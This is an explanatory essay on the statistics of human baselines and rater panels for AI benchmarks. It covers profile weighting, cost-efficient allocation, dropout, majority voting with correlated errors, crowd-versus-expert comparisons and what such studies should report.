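### What two people can tell about one question

A team may want to know which questions separate PhDs from undergraduates. Two people per profile on one question reveal almost nothing about that. The standard error of the gap on a single question is

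√(0.12² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.42,

because the factor of two for comparing two profiles cancels the division by two people. The 95% interval extends 0.82 in both directions on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1. Detecting a gap of 20 points on one question would take about 69 people per profile, all answering that question.

Pooling similar questions is more realistic. If 40 chemistry questions were spread over nearly all the batches, about 65 people per profile would each answer one of them, and the team could detect a gap of about 20 points on chemistry as a whole. Detecting smaller gaps would require more people or more chemistry questions per person.

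### Whose average it is

Suppose the three profiles have average scores of 0.70 (STEM PhDs), 0.62 (STEM undergraduates) and 0.55 (non-STEM undergraduates). These values are invented too. The average for "people" depends on how much each profile counts:

| Weights (STEM PhD / STEM undergraduate / non-STEM undergraduate) | Pooled mean |
|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.62 |
| 60 / 20 / 20, a panel that recruited mostly PhDs | 0.65 |
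| 2 / 15 / 83, a population with few PhDs | 0.56 |

A model that scores 0.60 is above the "human baseline" in the last row and below it in the other two, even though each person's performance is the same in all three rows. A pooled mean therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its weights.

Exclusions can change the weights after recruitment. Suppose each profile starts with 82 people and the team excludes 51 in total, as in GIM. With the same three averages, the plain mean of the remaining 195 would be 0.60 if all 51 were PhDs and 0.64 if all 51 were non-STEM undergraduates. Averaging the profile means with weights fixed in advance avoids this shift.

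Fixing the number of people from each profile, which statisticians call stratifying, also reduces sampling error. If a team draws 195 people at random from a population with equal thirds, it may get 75 PhDs or 55, which shifts the average. Recruiting exactly 65 from each profile removes this source of error. In the example, stratifying improves precision as much as recruiting 33 more people would. For the 2/15/83 population, the benefit equals only about nine more people, because most of that population belongs to one profile.

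A panel designed to compare profiles is inefficient for describing a population, and vice versa. If a team reweights an equal panel of 195 people to a 2/15/83 population split, the 65 PhDs contribute hardly anything, and the result is about as precise as one from 91 people recruited in those proportions. But a proportional panel of 195 would have only four PhDs, so it could detect a gap between PhDs and non-STEM undergraduates only if the gap were at least about 21 points. In this example, the gap is 15 points.

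### What the money buys

PhDs usually cost more. For the average over the panel, the most efficient number of people from each profile is proportional to

weight × spread / √cost,

where "spread" is the standard deviation of people's average scores within the profile. If the weights and spreads are equal and a PhD costs three times as much as an undergraduate, the ratio is 1/√3 : 1 : 1, or about 22% PhDs and 39% from each undergraduate profile.

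At $300 per PhD and $100 per undergraduate, 65 people from each profile cost $32,500. For $32,400, the team could have 50 PhDs and 87 people from each of the other profiles. The standard error of the equally weighted average would fall from 0.0107 to 0.0103, which is too little to justify a redesign. The standard error of the difference between the two undergraduate profiles would fall more, from 0.026 to 0.023, while that of the difference between PhDs and STEM undergraduates would stay about the same. An equal split is a reasonable default unless the costs per person differ by much more than this.

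The weights can matter more than the costs. If the aim is to describe the 2/15/83 population, the same formula gives about 1% PhDs.

Pay can also affect the scores. If PhDs earn three times as much for the same five hours, they may try harder, and the gap between profiles will partly reflect the pay. Offering everyone the same hourly rate would avoid this, but few PhDs may sign up at an undergraduate's rate, and those who do may be unusual. No pay scheme removes both problems, so the team should at least report what it paid each profile.

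Another choice is how many questions to buy from each person. Let *F* be the fixed cost of finding, checking and briefing one person, measured in answers. The most efficient number of questions per person is then

√(*F* × residual variance / between-person variance) = √(*F* × 0.16 / 0.0144) ≈ 3.3 × √*F*.

If recruiting someone costs as much as four answers, each person should answer about seven questions. Asking each person twenty questions is efficient if recruitment costs as much as 36 answers, or nine hours of work at 15 minutes per answer. That is a high recruitment cost for an undergraduate from an online platform, but it may be realistic for a specialist whose credentials need checking.

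Writing and reviewing the problems for a study can take more time than the panel does. Patel and colleagues estimate that each GIM problem took about 11 hours of expert time, or roughly 9,000 hours for all 820. The 246 participants had at most 1,230 hours in total. A second panel of the same size would have added about 14% of the time spent on the problems, ignoring recruitment costs and differences in pay.

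### Scarce experts, false credentials and people who leave

A larger budget can't make up for a shortage of experts. Suppose only 30 suitable PhDs exist or agree to take part. Comparing them with 65 undergraduates gives a standard error of 0.033. With 130 undergraduates it falls to 0.030, but even with a million it would be 0.027, because the uncertainty in the PhDs' results would remain. Matching people to questions by field makes the shortage worse, since the 30 PhDs may include only three chemists, two geneticists and one specialist in fluid dynamics. A team with too few experts could define each field slightly more broadly or restrict the test to the fields it can staff.

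Credential checks help keep participants out of the wrong group. If one in ten "STEM PhDs" actually performs like a STEM undergraduate, a true gap of 8 points between the two groups is measured as 7.2, and the team needs about 23% more people to detect it. Asking for a thesis title or a university email address costs much less than recruiting those extra people.

Teams can also use a qualification test, which online platforms have long allowed, but this changes who the profile describes. If a team accepts only PhDs who pass a short science test but takes undergraduates without one, some of the gap between the groups comes from the test. The team should either give everyone the same test and use the results to describe participants, or call the profile "PhDs who passed the screening".

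Dropout is harder to deal with, because the participants who struggle may be the most likely to leave. Suppose only the weakest 20% of the non-STEM undergraduates drop out. If ability has a standard deviation of 12 points, the average for those who stay is about 4 points higher than the full group's. Their gap with the STEM undergraduates then shrinks from 7 points to 3, which a study of this size would probably not detect.

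Replacing people who drop out restores the panel's size but not the abilities of those who left. The team can instead show how much dropout could matter by scoring the missing people in two ways. If 16 of 82 non-STEM undergraduates leave and the rest average 0.55, scoring the missing people as zero gives a group average of 0.44, while assuming they would have done as well as the others gives 0.55. Zero is too pessimistic if people left because their internet failed, so it also helps to ask them why they left.

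### When several raters vote

Rating panels raise a different problem, because teams often combine several raters' judgements of the same answer. With two options, such as a pH of 8 or 6.98, the simplest method is a majority vote. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.

If each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer looks tidier, the same formula gives 35%, so adding votes makes the result worse.

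| Number of raters | Each 70% accurate, independent errors | Each 40% accurate, independent errors | Each 70% accurate, but 20% of questions fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |

In the last column, raters share some of their errors. The majority vote can't exceed 80% accuracy there, because all the raters are wrong on the other 20% of questions. If they shared all their errors, the majority would be right 70% of the time, however many people voted.

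Real raters seem to share errors. On the 280 difficult sentences in the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, individuals were right 67.3% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. With the same individual accuracy but independent errors, a majority vote of just three raters would have been right about 75% of the time.

*Why LLMs Give In* includes a formula for how much averaging helps when raters' errors are correlated. With *k* raters and a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of one rater. For two raters, this ratio is 0.75 if the correlation is assumed to be 0.5, and 0.5 if their errors are independent. Adding more raters with the same 0.5 correlation never brings the ratio below 0.5, so even a hundred of them reduce variance slightly less than two independent raters. Mixing profiles could therefore improve a rating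 panel if people with different training make different mistakes.

A simple majority vote can waste that advantage. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two novices who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. Giving each vote a weight of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), where *a* is the rater's accuracy, solves this. The expert's vote then counts 2.20 and each novice's 0.41, so it takes six novices who agree to overrule the expert. If the novices' errors aren't independent, six may be too few to justify overruling the expert.

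### How many non-experts match one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) measured how many non-experts it takes to match an expert. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall, with ten workers rating each headline. Six experts had already rated the same headlines, and the researchers judged the quality of a person's ratings by how closely they correlated with the other experts' ratings.

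| What people rated | One expert | Ten non-experts, averaged | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative overall | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | Not reached with 10 |

Across all seven affect ratings, it took an average of four non-experts to match one expert. This often-quoted number depends heavily on the task. Snow and colleagues chose tasks that untrained people could learn easily, and the experts didn't agree much about anger or surprise. The study also compared one expert with the average of several non-experts. Averaging reduces noise in anyone's ratings, so four experts would also have done better than one.

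If novices are right only 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote needs about 40 of them to match an expert who is right 90% of the time. If novices are right less than half the time, no number is enough. The crowd workers in the translation study by Freitag's team may have been right less than half the time on some pairs of translations.

The non-experts sometimes caught errors in the experts' labels. When they had to say which kind of president a sentence referred to, their majority vote differed from the official label in only one of 177 cases. In that case, the official label for the Egyptian president was wrongly "head of a company", and nine out of ten workers had rejected it.

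Snow and colleagues also tried weighting the votes. They used examples with expert labels to estimate how often each worker gave each answer when it was right and when it was wrong. Compared with a plain majority vote, weighting improved accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points in judging which of two events came first. A mixed panel can use the same method if its experts label a sample of the items the non-experts rate. Each person, rather than each group, should have their own weights, since some undergraduates will be better raters than some PhDs.

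Whether non-experts save money depends on how much less they cost than experts. The researchers paid $2 for all 7,000 ratings of headlines, so collecting four times as many ratings was still very cheap. But if it takes four non-experts to match one expert, and an expert costs only three times as much as a non-expert, hiring the expert is cheaper.

### More raters or more items

A team with money for a fixed number of ratings also has to decide how many items to rate and how many raters to assign to each. For an average score, more items usually win. Suppose the quality of a model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 0.30, single ratings add noise of 0.40, and the team can afford 600 ratings, each from a different person:

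| Items | Raters per item | Standard error of the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.024 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.042 |

All three plans have 600 ratings, so they average out the raters' noise equally well, but only more items can average out the differences between items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings, showing that for the same budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

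Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the answer depends on what the team measures. They simulated two models based on five sets of human ratings, including ratings of toxicity and chatbot safety. One gave responses in the same proportions as the human raters, and the other added some noise. They then looked for the smallest budget at which the difference between the models was significant.

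One or two raters per item usually worked best when models were scored on how often their most common response matched the raters' most common response. For the chatbot safety data, the best result came from 1,000 items with one rating each. When the full spread of responses was compared instead, the best result for the same data came from 500 ratings with 80 raters per item, or only about six items.

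A majority vote hides how many raters disagreed. If 55% of people call a comment toxic and 45% don't, a model that reproduces this split and a model that labels the comment toxic every time both match the majority. Distinguishing the two models requires the full distribution of ratings, which takes many raters per item to measure.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this work for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that teams often need more than ten. This applies when the team also wants to measure disagreement between raters. It doesn't justify using ten chemists to check an item with one correct answer, such as a pH of 6.98.

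Even for measuring the full spread of responses, the best number of raters per item depends on the statistic. With the same budget of 500 ratings on chatbot safety, the confidence interval for the difference between the models was narrowest with seven raters per item rather than 80. Using 80 raters per item would also limit the panel to about six conversations, a poor sample of what people discuss with a chatbot. The simulation also treated a person's ratings of different items as unrelated, which Pandita and colleagues later showed underestimates the required budgets.

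To compare how opinions vary within each of three profiles, a team that wants ten raters per item needs ten from each profile, or 30 ratings per item. Doing this for every item is expensive. It is cheaper to have one person from each profile rate most items and use ten from each only for a random subset.

Such a subset is also necessary for measuring inter-rater agreement, which needs at least two ratings of the same item. The power analysis in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) gives an idea of its size. With 200 conversations and five raters for each, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an intraclass correlation as low as about 0.06. A subset that large can show whether raters agree at all, but comparing agreement between profiles would take more data.

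### What a mixed panel should publish

Many papers leave out the information these calculations require. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed by hand 284 computational linguistics papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people evaluated long texts, and analysed more than 1,800 others with the help of a language model. It checked the papers against 20 criteria and found that they often under-reported details, including who the raters were.

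AI developers' own reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

For a human baseline, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If they summarise the human results with a measure that is neither the mean nor the one used for the model, they should briefly justify the choice. This would apply, for example, if they compared the best human attempt with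 the model's average score. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

A single "number of participants" and a single average are too little for a mixed panel, because a reader can't recover the profiles from them. The numbers need to appear separately for each profile, as in this invented example:

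| | STEM PhDs | STEM undergraduates | Non-STEM undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Kept | 70 | 66 | 59 |
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Standard error, with people as the unit | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Weight in the headline average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The team should also report the reasons for exclusions, the pay, how it assigned questions and whether it fixed the weights before seeing the scores. It should release the score for each answer, with an anonymous code that shows which answers came from the same person. Without these codes, nobody else can separate differences between people from residual noise, and Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit them. Codes may not be enough to keep people anonymous in small fields. If the panel has only one specialist in fluid dynamics, for example, the team may have to list a broader field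 for that person or none.

Readers can apply their own weights using only the table. They can calculate an average of 0.56 (standard error 0.016) for the 2/15/83 population, or use 0.70 to compare a model with STEM PhDs.
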